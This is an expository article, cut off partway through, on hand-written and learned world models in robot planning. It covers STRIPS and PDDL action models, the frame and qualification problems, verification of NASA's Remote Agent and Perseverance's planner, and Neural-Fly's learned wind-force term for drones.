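# Learned and hand-written world models in robot planning

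## What a robot's world model contains and what it means to check one

In robotics, a world model is whatever a robot uses to predict the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. It may be a page of logical rules or a neural network with billions of weights. A robot needs a world model to plan because planning involves comparing the outcomes of possible actions before taking them. For example, a robot asked to move a cup from a table to a shelf can use its model to predict the results of different motions, reject those with bad predicted outcomes, and move only when it has found a sequence that should put the cup on the shelf. Without a model, it could try motions at random, but it might break the cup.

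For decades, engineers wrote world models by hand. Robots now learn parts, and sometimes all, of them from experience, which makes it less obvious how to tell what a model predicts or whether its predictions are good.

The term has several other uses. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason with "small-scale models" of reality. The essay sorts today's systems by whether they output pixels, states or actions. Planning depends on predicting states. A program that draws a motionless cup from a new angle does not predict what happens when a gripper closes on the cup.

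### Rules and equations

For each action the robot can take, an action model lists what must be true beforehand (the preconditions) and what the action makes true or false (the effects). Engineers write both using predicates, which are statements about objects, such as holding(cup), that are true or false in a given state.

Take a robot with one gripper, standing at a table. Its action pick(x) requires on-table(x) and hand-empty. It makes holding(x) true and the other two false. The action place(x) puts the object on a shelf: it requires holding(x), makes on-shelf(x) and hand-empty true, and makes holding(x) false. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard input language for planning programs, the pair looks like this:

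```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))

(:action place
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (on-shelf ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

A state is the set of facts that are true, and anything missing from the set counts as false (the "closed-world assumption"). Write Pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, Add(a) for the facts it makes true and Del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is possible in state s when Pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

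s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

The formula is standard. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) both give it in this form. Suppose a cup and a bowl are on the table and the goal is on-shelf(cup). A two-step plan works out as follows.

| Step | Why the step is possible | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | on-table(cup), on-table(bowl), hand-empty |
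| pick(cup) | on-table(cup) and hand-empty are true | holding(cup), on-table(bowl) |
| place(cup) | holding(cup) is true | on-shelf(cup), hand-empty, on-table(bowl) |

The planner finds this by trying the possible actions. At the start it can pick the cup or the bowl. After pick(cup) it can only place the cup, because the hand is full. With twenty objects there would be 61 possible facts and over two quintillion (2⁶¹) combinations of them, most of them physically impossible, but the same two rules would still be enough.

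Other questions about the cup have numbers for answers. For these a robot needs a dynamics model, a function f that computes the next numerical state z′ from the present state z and an action a:

z′ = f(z, a).

Suppose two fingers hold the cup still in mid-air. Let z consist of the cup's height h and its upward speed v, and let the action be the force F with which each finger presses. Friction can carry a load of up to 2μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup. If that is at least the cup's weight mg, a cup at rest stays at rest. If it is less, the cup slides, and over a short time Δt

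h′ = h + vΔt and v′ = v − (g − 2μF/m)Δt.

In a made-up but plausible example, the cup has a mass of 300 grams, so it weighs about 2.9 newtons, and each finger presses on it with 5 newtons. If the china is dry (μ = 0.5), friction can support up to 5 newtons, so the cup stays in place. If it is wet (μ = 0.2), friction can support only 2 newtons, so the cup slips, and after a tenth of a second it is falling at about 0.3 metres per second.

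Which form of world model a robot needs depends on the decision it has to make. In Quartey's example, a task planner may only need a prediction of whether a door ends up open, while a motion planner needs the resulting geometry and a controller may need speeds and contact forces. Many robots combine an action model with numerical predictions. The robot uses the action model to determine that picking comes before placing. It then grasps the object with a skill, a controller that carries out one action over many motor commands, with the help of numerical predictions. The numbers in z can be physical quantities such as heights and speeds or, in systems such as V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent state, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image.

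An action model gives no outcome for an action whose preconditions are false, whereas an equation or a network returns an answer for any input, even when that answer is nonsense.

The format of pick and place is more than fifty years old. From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute ran Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and touch sensors that found its way between rooms and pushed boxes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical notes. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described Shakey's planner, also called STRIPS, while it was still being programmed. The planner gave every action a precondition formula, an "add list" and a "delete list". The paper used "world model" for the description of a single state, so in its terms an action turns one world model into another. In 1998 a committee created PDDL so that planning programs could compete on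 the same problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes a language meant to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice to the planner. Research on learning such rules goes back to at least 1993, when AAAI, the American AI society, held a workshop called *Learning Action Models*. It included papers on learning planning operators by experiment and on learning action models by watching other agents.

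### What the rules leave out

The bowl stays on the table in every row of the trace, even though pick(cup) doesn't mention it, because under the formula for s′, facts outside Add(a) and Del(a) carry over. Ordinary logic doesn't carry facts over automatically. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, which treated planning as theorem proving, needed an explicit axiom for each thing an action left alone, for example that a box stays where it is when the robot drives off. Nilsson and Fikes complained that after every such move in the search, the program might have to prove again that the box had not moved.

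The frame problem is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, listing everything explicitly takes almost M × N axioms for M actions and N properties, so a household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. STRIPS and PDDL avoid this by having the engineer name only the relations that an action affects, while the planner assumes that the rest persist. *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version of the problem as "more-or-less solved".

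The convention saves effort but is sometimes wrong. Suppose a spoon is standing in the cup and the robot's model records it as on-table(spoon). The rule for pick(cup) doesn't change that fact, so the model still places the spoon on the table after the robot has moved it to the shelf with the cup. An engineer who anticipates this can write a conditional effect, as in the PDDL manual's example of a briefcase whose movement also moves whatever is inside it. STRIPS handled a related problem by storing derived facts, such as two boxes being next to each other, along with the positions they were derived from, so that the planner could discard the derived fact once a box had moved. Both methods depend on someone having foreseen the connection.

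Preconditions also have a gap, and it is harder to tolerate. John McCarthy called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. Similarly, a robot can pick up a cup only if the cup is dry enough to grip, light enough to lift, not glued to the table, and so on.

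McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning in which a program concludes that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. A program that learns the boat leaks should drop its conclusion that the boat is usable. McCarthy acknowledged that someone solving a puzzle may treat the assumption that nothing else interferes as a rule of inference, but that at a real river it is a conjecture. The precondition list of pick(x) is also a conjecture, because a wet cup may slip even when both preconditions are true.

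### Four things to write or learn

When the cup falls, the error may be in any of four parts of the model. An engineer can write each part by hand or have a program learn it.

The vocabulary is the set of predicates or, in a dynamics model, the quantities that make up z. It limits what the rest of the model can express. If the model has no predicate wet(x), no rule can treat wet cups differently, however many of them the robot drops. Shakey's engineers picked their predicates by hand, with separate sets for doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself. They deliberately left the set for objects incomplete and planned to add to it as experiments required.

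The rules connect the terms in the vocabulary. Examples are the preconditions and effects of pick, or the form of the equation for a sliding cup. The numerical parameters are the values in those rules, here the mass m and the coefficient of friction μ. Even with the right equation, a wrong μ can make the prediction as bad as the wrong equation would. Shakey's model, an early example, allowed for errors in its numbers by storing error estimates alongside the values for the robot's position and heading.

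Grounding is the procedure that decides from sensor data whether a predicate is true. (Planning researchers also use the word for filling in a rule's variables with objects.) For holding(cup), the procedure might check whether the fingers stopped before they met. Checking only that the robot sent the command to close them is not enough because, as Quartey points out, the command is poor evidence that the robot is holding anything. The closed-world assumption is risky here too, since a camera can fail to detect a cup that is there. Researchers at SRI made grounding easier by changing the robot's surroundings, which is help that a robot in somebody's kitchen doesn't have. They painted the boxes plain red, grey or white, having given up black because it returned too little light to the range-finder, and they chose floor tiles without visible markings.

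Each of these parts can be written by hand or learned from data. A robot might keep the engineers' equation and estimate μ from a few dozen lifts. A program might take the predicates as given and work out the rules from the states before and after each observed action. A neural network can learn all the parts together, but then it may have no separate place where one could look up the friction or the rule.

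### Reading, proving and testing

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model's contents by reading them and foresee its predictions. The rule for pick is easy to interpret because anyone who has read it can foresee that the robot will not reach for the bowl while holding the cup. The friction equation is also easy to interpret for readers who know school physics. A network trained on the same lifts might predict slips more accurately, but nobody could foresee its predictions without running it.

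Readable names can mislead, though. A planner would produce the same plans if the predicate holding were named p17, so the name doesn't guarantee anything about the world. If the grounding procedure makes holding(cup) true whenever the fingers stop before fully closing, it will also be true when they have closed on a tea towel, and a person who trusts the name will wrongly expect the robot to have the cup.

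Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a model, program or plan has a stated property. The table above, for example, proves that the plan reaches its goal in the model. Proofs can also cover every plan at once. Suppose that at the start the hand is empty and no holding fact is true. The action pick(x) is possible only when hand-empty is true, and afterwards there is exactly one holding fact. The action place(x) removes that fact and restores hand-empty. So in this model the robot never holds two things, however many objects there are and however long the plan is, which testing alone could not establish. The proof applies only to the model. In Quartey's formulation, a plan that is correct by construction is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its action model.

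Validation means testing whether the model matches the real world. Engineers outside robotics also distinguish it from verification. The IEEE standard for verification and validation separates whether a product conforms to its requirements from whether it satisfies its intended use. According to the standard's scope text, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, validation includes checking whether software correctly models physical laws and rests on proper assumptions. Validating pick(x) means having the robot pick up many cups. If 300 independent lifts all succeed, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% for cups and conditions like those in the trial. If every cup was dry, the trial provides very little evidence about wet ones.

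Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. The rule for pick is readable but false for some cups. A network might work for ten thousand lifts even though no one can read it or prove anything about it.

Suppose the robot carries out its verified plan on a wet cup. The fingers close and lift, but the cup slides out and breaks on the floor. The model's state after pick(cup) contains holding(cup), even though the hand is empty. Unless the software checks the sensors again, the robot moves its empty hand to the shelf, opens its fingers and records on-shelf(cup). Every step of the proof is still valid, but the proof relies on the false premise that pick(cup) leads to holding(cup) whenever its two preconditions are true. No proof inside the model could have exposed that error.

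One repair is to add wet(x) to the vocabulary and make dryness a precondition, provided the robot can detect water. Another is to have the skill press harder: at 8 newtons per finger, friction on the wet cup carries 3.2 newtons, which is just enough. The robot can also run the grounding procedure for holding(cup) again after the lift and make a new plan if the cup is not in its grip. Shakey's builders relied heavily on this kind of check. Nilsson's collection warns programmers that a movement can finish without succeeding, because a roll can also end when the robot bumps into something, and a separate executive program, PLANEX, monitored the actions of a plan as Shakey carried them out. Checking after the lift doesn't stop the cup from slipping, but it keeps the error out of the rest of the plan.

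The nine cases that follow are ordered roughly from least to most learned. The first are spacecraft whose planning models engineers wrote in full. Next are drones that keep the textbook equations and learn only the terms that nobody could write down. After that, systems learn the rules from data, then the predicates, and eventually a neural network learns nearly the whole model from video. The later cases also include attempts to interpret trained models and to build safety checks into them, so they don't fit the order exactly.

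## Spacecraft and a Mars rover that plan with models written by engineers

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe testing new technology such as an ion engine. It ran the probe for most of a day and, after a fault, for another six hours later that week. It was the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft. Ground teams normally send a probe a timed list of commands. They sent Remote Agent goals instead, such as running the engine for at most twelve hours or spending an hour a day on finding the probe's position. The software planned the details on board, using a world model that engineers had written entirely by hand.

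### Three programs and what engineers wrote for them

Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the reasoning code was general-purpose. For another mission, engineers would keep that code and write new models.

The planner's model had to represent time, which the rules for pick and place leave out. It represented the spacecraft as parallel timelines, for example one for the engine, one for the camera and one for the direction the probe pointed. Every activity or condition filled an interval on a timeline, and the engineers' rules stated which other intervals it required and when. The rule for thrusting required the engine to be on standby immediately before and after, and the probe to point in one fixed direction throughout. It also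 reserved 2,416 watts of power. Someone who knew the engine could check such a rule by reading it.

In the model, finding the probe's position required pictures of asteroids, and each picture required the camera to be on and pointing at its target. If the probe was pointing elsewhere, the planner had to add a turn that fit between the activities before and after it. The planner got the list of asteroids and the length of each turn from the probe's existing navigation and attitude-control software, rather than from the model's rules. A plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the flight computer.

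The executive broke each planned activity into commands and ran many tasks at once. Engineers wrote procedures for it that included alternative series of commands. For example, a request for thrust led to one series if the engine was on standby and another if it was already firing.

For Livingstone, engineers described each component as a set of modes. A valve might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. In the closed mode, the flow is zero, a command to open moves the valve to the open mode, and a failure can happen at any time. Livingstone tracked the executive's commands and predicted roughly what the sensors should read. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted them. For example, if the executive switches the camera off but the switch's position sensor still reads "on", either the switch or the sensor has failed. If a separate sensor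 shows that current is still flowing, a stuck switch explains both readings with a single fault.

Engineers cannot list every way a part might fail, which is McCarthy's qualification problem again. Most components therefore had an extra mode, "unknown", that was compatible with any behaviour, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed even if nobody had described the fault.

### A deadlock in the program that carried out the plans

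Remote Agent took control of the probe on the morning of Monday 17 May. Its planner soon alarmed the team by searching for the first plan along a different path than in rehearsals, but the plan was correct. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues trace the difference to a file of asteroids that did not match the copy on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Over the following hours the probe photographed asteroids, made a new plan when the team simulated a stuck camera switch, and started its engine.

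Around seven on Tuesday morning, controllers realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive was stuck. They collected what information they could and ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met. By late afternoon the team had traced the problem to a deadlock, in which two of the executive's parallel tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. More than 300 hours of system-level tests on the ground had not revealed the deadlock, which appeared within a day of flight.

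The error was in the executive, the program that carried out plans. The planner's model of thrusting was correct, and the plan included the step that would have ended the thrusting, but the executive never got to that step. A proof that the plan reached its goal in the model, like the one for the cup, would not have helped.

The team wrote a correction the same day. The mission's managers decided not to send it, because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. On Friday Remote Agent flew a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining objectives, but another fault occurred when a message about the engine's state got lost on its way to Remote Agent, making its estimate of that state wrong. This failure of grounding happened to do no harm. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating the sensor messages periodically would have prevented it, and that the team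 had considered such repeats out of scope for an experiment.

### How a model checker finds a missed signal

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used SPIN, a model checker. Model checkers search all the states a system can reach for violations of a stated property.

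The error was in a background process, called a daemon, that protected running tasks. If a task needed the camera on, it locked that condition in a table, while a database recorded the true conditions on board. Whenever the table or the database changed, the daemon compared them and interrupted any task that relied on a locked condition that no longer held. Between comparisons, it waited for a signal that something had changed. Because changes could also occur while the daemon was busy, each signal added one to a counter, which the daemon read before waiting again.

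| Step | Daemon | Rest of the software | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | compares table and database, which agree | | 7 |
| 2 | reads the counter, finds no change, and is about to wait | | 7 |
| 3 | | the camera fails and a signal goes out | 8 |
| 4 | starts waiting for a signal | | 8 |

A signal wakes only processes that are already waiting, and at step 3 the daemon has not yet begun to wait. It misses the signal and then starts waiting, while some task continues as if the camera were working. The daemon would wake at the next change, but in the code that failed in flight, no later change could wake the task that missed its signal. Only a second task could wake it, and that task was itself waiting for a signal from the first, so both waited forever.

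Tests are bad at finding this because the signal has to arrive in the short gap between steps 2 and 4, and testers don't control the order in which a computer runs parallel tasks. SPIN, a model checker, works through the possible orders itself. It defines a state as each process's position in its code together with the values of all variables. Starting from the initial state, it generates every state that one step by any process could lead to, then repeats this for each new state, skipping those it has already visited. The search therefore includes the order in the table, however improbable it is.

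The search is practical because it skips states it has already visited. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. The method's main limitation is that variables multiply the number of states, sometimes beyond what any computer can search.

Havelund and colleagues checked, among other things, that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks relying on it eventually stop. In SPIN's temporal logic this reads

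□(broken → ◇informed),

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". They found five errors: four in the timing of parallel processes and one harmless inefficiency. For the daemon they suggested making the check and the wait a single uninterruptible step, which programmers call a critical section.

The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Preparing them took about 12 person-weeks, because some 3,000 lines of Lisp had to be reduced to 500 lines in SPIN's language, with only a few tasks and conditions. The search was exhaustive for those 500 lines, but it could have missed errors in the original program, because nobody proved that the simplification preserved them all.

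The error remained in the flight software partly because the 1997 study was meant to evaluate the method, and the researchers were neither assigned nor staffed to check the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended, repeating a known mistake in a new place.

After the deadlock, the NASA group tested its method by obtaining the executive's source code on a Friday without being told where the error was. By Sunday morning, a model checker had reproduced the deadlock. This is good evidence that the method can find such errors quickly, although the group already knew that the trouble involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some of its members also read through the code first, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and recognised the pattern from 1997.

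### Checking the models of the spacecraft

In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) wanted to prove that the planner's model led only to plans that met the mission's requirements. They thought they could prove this for some requirements but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, so they ran tests instead.

A planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing none in time. It is easy to detect when no plan arrives. To detect a wrong plan, a program needs a standard of correctness other than the model, because a rule in the model may be false and a plan that follows it will be wrong. The team therefore wrote a separate set of requirements in logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed them in English. A program then checked every plan against these requirements.

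The tests varied twenty inputs, including the start time, the health of the camera and the length of turns. Even with only three values each, these inputs would have about 3.5 billion combinations, so the team instead used 126 tests in which every pair of chosen values occurred together at least once. It added 119 tests that changed one value at a time from a case known to work, which made failures easier to explain. Together, the two sets caught 88% of the known bugs that led to a wrong plan or no plan.

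One bug that the tests missed depended on three quantities together: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next session of asteroid pictures began, and how long the turn between them lasted. Tests of pairs of quantities can't reliably find such a bug. Another gap arose because the tests assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour.

Two months before the flight, the mission's managers asked for changes that led the team to compress the scenario from six days to two. With less slack between activities, the planner sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. The team identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. According to Nayak and colleagues, the planner would still have failed for about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for that case and went ahead with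 the flight.

Livingstone's models suited a model checker better, because each component had only a few modes and each variable only a few values. *From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, describes a program that automatically translates these models into the input language of the model checker SMV. SMV uses logical formulas to handle whole sets of states at once, whereas SPIN visits states one at a time. The formula "valve 1 is closed", for example, represents every state in which that valve is closed, whatever the other components are doing. With the translator, engineers could check whether every mode was reachable and whether a component's rules ever required two different next modes at once. They found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which had already been through extensive ordinary testing.

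The same method worked on a Livingstone model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars. The model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV could process it in under a minute. Pecheur (2006) reports that the analysis exposed a mistake in how the model represented flow. Engineers still have to test a real valve to find out whether it behaves like the modelled one.

A model checker applied to a planning model explores every sequence of actions the rules permit, including those no planner would choose. Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that it can therefore report faults that a sound planner would never reach while solving a planning problem. Engineers may then spend time repairing a rule that was causing no problems.

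### Perseverance replans from what it measures

Remote Agent was an experiment that could be switched off with a single command. NASA's Perseverance rover has relied on its Onboard Planner for everyday work on Mars since 5 October 2023. The planner takes a list of activities from the ground team and decides when the rover should do each one, run its heaters, and sleep.

The rover's hand-written model mainly covers energy, heating and how long activities take. The rover uses more power awake than its supply provides, so it sleeps for parts of the Martian day to recharge its battery. Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before use. Warming them takes longer in the cold of the morning, but two activities that use the same heated zone can share the heating. The model gives each activity an expected duration and a range around it.

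Ground teams used to make these predictions themselves and fix the times in advance. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that they padded the times because they couldn't know exactly how cold an arm joint would be the next morning or how long a drive would take, and an activity that overran could disrupt the next one. They assumed the cold end of the forecast, added time to each activity and accepted the waste. Telemetry from the earlier rover Curiosity showed it sitting idle because heating had finished sooner than predicted.

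The Onboard Planner avoids much of this waste by replanning from measurements. In a made-up example, the ground team expects an instrument to need 60 minutes of heating before an observation at 11:00, so under the old system the heater comes on at 10:00. On the day, the rover's sensors measure a warmer temperature than forecast, for which the heating table gives 35 minutes. The planner can therefore start the heater at 10:25 and let the rover sleep longer. This counts as replanning and not as learning because the planner has only looked up a different row in an unchanged table.

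When an activity ends early, fails or runs late, the rover's planner recomputes the schedule from the actual time and battery charge. It also does this each time the rover wakes up and about once an hour while it is awake. In between, a simpler routine checks every second whether the next activity can start earlier or has to start later.

Activities can then share one margin. Suppose four activities each need 15 minutes of padding to be reasonably safe. A fixed timetable needs a full hour of padding, because time that one activity saves is not available to the next. With a shared margin, 15 × √4 = 30 minutes protects the end of the sequence equally well if the overruns are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, because the uncertainty of the total grows only with the square root of the number of activities.

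The planner also improves some of the science. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range. Padded heating times often left it warmer than ideal, and starting the heating later brings it closer to that range.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, or Martian days, up from 257 plans and 429 sols at the end of January. In that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. One of them, from a rock called Cheyava Falls, may preserve signs of ancient microbial life.

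The planner's contribution is harder to measure because no rover can repeat a day under the old system. The best indication comes from "optional" activities, which run only if enough time and energy are left over. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that the ground team had directly requested. This high rate suggests that the predictions from Earth were still cautious.

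### How the rover team came to trust it

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a design that gives up some planning ability to be predictable. Remote Agent's planner could undo a bad choice and try another, but it sometimes used all its allotted time doing so. Perseverance's planner places activities one after another and never moves one it has already placed. It can therefore miss a schedule that would have fitted everything in, so on some days the ground team has to consider the order of placement.

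In return, the team could prove that the planner always finishes, by showing that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the algorithm. An early part, a numerical search for when to start heating, prevented this proof, so the engineers replaced it with a table lookup that takes a fixed amount of time. Limiting the planner's running time matters because its computer has about a fiftieth of a modern phone's computing power and also runs software that keeps the rover working.

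The team also relied on testing and on experience with the rover. It ran 182 test cases and filed 59 problem reports. It dropped a planned campaign of randomised tests because it had better data from around 500 sols of real plans, with measured durations, temperatures and battery levels. Reich and Chien note that the randomised tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. The team then ran three short trials on Mars in mid-2023, and more than 150 staff took a training course before the switch.

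Six problems had appeared in flight by February 2025, but none has forced the team to return to fixed timetables. As of September 2025, the team had used them again only for conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

### What writing the models by hand cost

Writing the models took a lot of work. Remote Agent cost about $8 million to develop, including the reasoning programs as well as the models. Its team filed 580 problem reports in two years. Of these, 233 were about the planner, and about 45% of those concerned its model. The hard part was getting knowledge from the spacecraft experts. AI specialists wrote the models, with a separate group for each of the three programs, so anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent handled the engine had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues recommend letting spacecraft experts write the models themselves. They also found that parts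 of a model could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. These errors are hard to find because each rule may look right on its own, and the conflict appears only when the planner combines them.

Changing a rule was easy compared with testing the change. A typical round of planner tests took nearly six work-weeks, three of which went into updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mostly because the model or the planner's interfaces had changed. As the flight approached, a review board rejected more and more corrections, including six of the last ten, because a known bug that the team could work around seemed safer than an untested fix.

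The models needed little revision. Bernard and colleagues report that the models used by the executive and Livingstone stayed the same for a year and a half, and that engineers changed the planner's models only to make its search more efficient. They attribute this stability to the models' coarse level of detail. For example, a rule that a closed valve has no flow remains correct even after engineers learn most new facts about the valve.

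Engineers can also check a fixed model before launch. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, warns that such checking becomes problematic for systems that modify their own behaviour, and suggests that such a system might have to verify each change on board before adopting it. However, a fixed model also keeps its mistakes. If Perseverance's table overstates the heating time by ten minutes every morning, replanning can recover the ten minutes each day, but the next morning's schedule will start with the same error. A learned correction to the table could remove the error.

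## Learning the unknown terms in hand-written physics: drones in wind and damaged robots

Engineers know almost all of the equation that governs a drone's flight in wind. Newton's second law gives the drone's acceleration from its mass, gravity and the thrust of its rotors. The unknown term is the force of the moving air, which depends on the wind and on the drone's speed and tilt. Simple drag formulas are too inaccurate for fast manoeuvres, and detailed airflow simulations need a lot of computation and assume a steady wind.

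In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues kept the equation and had a neural network learn only the missing force. They trained the network beforehand on recordings of flights in several winds. During flight, their controller, Neural-Fly, adjusts only twelve numbers, 50 times a second. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks to within a fixed limit.

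### A known equation with one learned term

For the drone's position, the equation is

m dv/dt = mg + u + f,

where m is the mass, v the velocity, g gravity, u the thrust of the rotors and f the force of the air. Engineers call f a residual, because it is what remains after they subtract the known forces from mass times measured acceleration. If a 2.6-kilogram drone accelerates sideways by 0.7 metres per second squared more than its thrust explains, the residual force is about 1.8 newtons. Neural-Fly approximates it as

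f ≈ φ(x)a.

The input x is eleven numbers giving the drone's velocity, its orientation and the commands to its four rotors. The network φ uses them to compute four basis functions, each describing one way the force varies with the drone's motion. The vector a holds four coefficients for each direction in space, which set how strongly each basis function contributes in the current wind. The network's nearly 7,000 weights stay fixed in flight.

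O'Connell and colleagues proved that, with enough basis functions, this form can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired. Only flight tests could show whether four are enough for a real drone.

### Training in six winds

The team flew the drone along random paths for two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. A wall of 1,296 fans produced the wind. The twelve minutes of flight gave 36,000 measurements, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

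Each round of training uses data from one wind. The program finds the coefficients a that best fit 128 measurements. It then tests these coefficients on 256 other measurements from the same wind and changes φ to reduce the error. Over many rounds, φ becomes a set of patterns for which a little data is enough to find good coefficients. This is a form of meta-learning, training a model so that it can adapt quickly later.

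A drone leans further into a stronger wind, so its tilt is a clue to the wind speed. During training, the network could learn to infer the wind from the tilt and include its effect in φ, leaving *a* almost the same in every wind. It might then predict strong-wind forces whenever the drone leaned over, even if the drone was only accelerating in still air. The team therefore trained a second network to identify which of the six winds a measurement came from, using φ's output, and penalised φ when the answer was right. With this penalty, the model made smaller errors on flights it had not trained on.

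Parts of the finished model are easy to interpret. The terms for mass and thrust are ordinary physics, and φ(x)a is a force in newtons that one can compare with a measurement. When the team plotted the fitted coefficients a, those from similar wind speeds lay close together, so they work as a rough label for the wind. The network φ is harder to interpret because its four basis functions don't correspond to named physical effects.

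### One update in flight

In the air, the controller corrects a from two errors. The prediction error is the gap between the predicted force φa and the measured force y. The tracking error s is the drone's velocity error plus a multiple of its position error. The coefficients then change at the rate

da/dt = −λa − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs.

The term −λa slowly pulls the coefficients back to zero, which stops them from drifting when the flight provides little information about them. R is larger when the force measurements are noisier. The matrix P sets the speed of learning. The controller also updates P, so that coefficients change faster while they are still uncertain.

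This made-up example has one direction and two basis functions. At this moment φ = (2, 1) and a = (0.5, 0.2), so the predicted sideways force is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 newtons. The measured force is 1.8 newtons, and the drone is off its path in the direction of the wind, with s = 0.1. For simplicity, P and R equal 1 and λ equals 0.1.

| Part of the update | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
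|---|---|---|
| pull towards zero | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| prediction error | +1.20 | +0.60 |
| tracking error | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| total rate per second | +1.35 | +0.68 |
| change in 0.02 seconds | +0.027 | +0.014 |

The new coefficients are about (0.527, 0.214), and the predicted force rises to 1.27 newtons. The controller subtracts this force from its command, so the drone now pushes slightly harder against the wind. After 25 such steps, or half a second of flight, the prediction would be close to 1.8 newtons.

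### What the stability proof guarantees

Learning the force from the prediction error alone could make the drone unstable. O'Connell and colleagues warn that this can happen when an estimator is simply attached to a controller, because the estimate and the flight affect each other. The proof shows how the tracking term prevents this instability.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures the total error and is zero only when there is none. For one direction and one coefficient it is

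V = ms² + ã²/P,

where ã is the difference between the estimated coefficient and the best one. The drone's motion contributes −2sφã to the rate at which V changes. The tracking term in the update contributes +2sφã, so the two cancel whatever φ is. For W = √V, what is left satisfies

dW/dt ≤ −αW + B,

where α is a positive rate and B is a bound on the disturbances. If α is 2 per second and B is 0.1, for example, W has to shrink whenever it is above 0.05, so it ends up at 0.05 or below. The drone may never follow its path exactly, but its error shrinks exponentially fast to within a bounded region. For the position error e, the theorem gives the size of that region as

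lim ‖e‖ ≤ sup [C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)].

Here d is the part of the force that φ cannot represent even with the best coefficients, and ε is the noise in the measured force. The last bracket grows with the pull towards zero and with how fast the wind changes. The constants depend on φ and the controller's settings.

The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate. O'Connell and colleagues show that the error stays bounded even if φ is zero everywhere, meaning the controller has learned nothing. A worse network makes d larger, which widens the region the error can occupy. Stating a limit in centimetres would require a bound on d for the winds the drone will meet, and twelve minutes of training flights can't provide that bound for a storm.

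Some of the theorem's assumptions can also fail. One is that the drone produces the force its controller commands. The test drone's rotors could lift at most 2.2 times its weight, and it had to tilt before it could push sideways. Computing and communication added a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds. If countering a gust takes more thrust than the rotors can produce, the equation in the proof no longer describes the drone. O'Connell and colleagues write that flight near the limits of the motors needs further research.

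### How closely the drone followed its path

The team compared controllers on a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide, which the drone flew in 6.28 seconds. A standard nonlinear controller corrected for wind by slowly accumulating past errors. Two adaptive methods, INDI and L1, estimated the missing force directly from recent measurements. The team also ran Neural-Fly's update law with a constant in place of the trained network. The table gives the mean distance from the path in centimetres.

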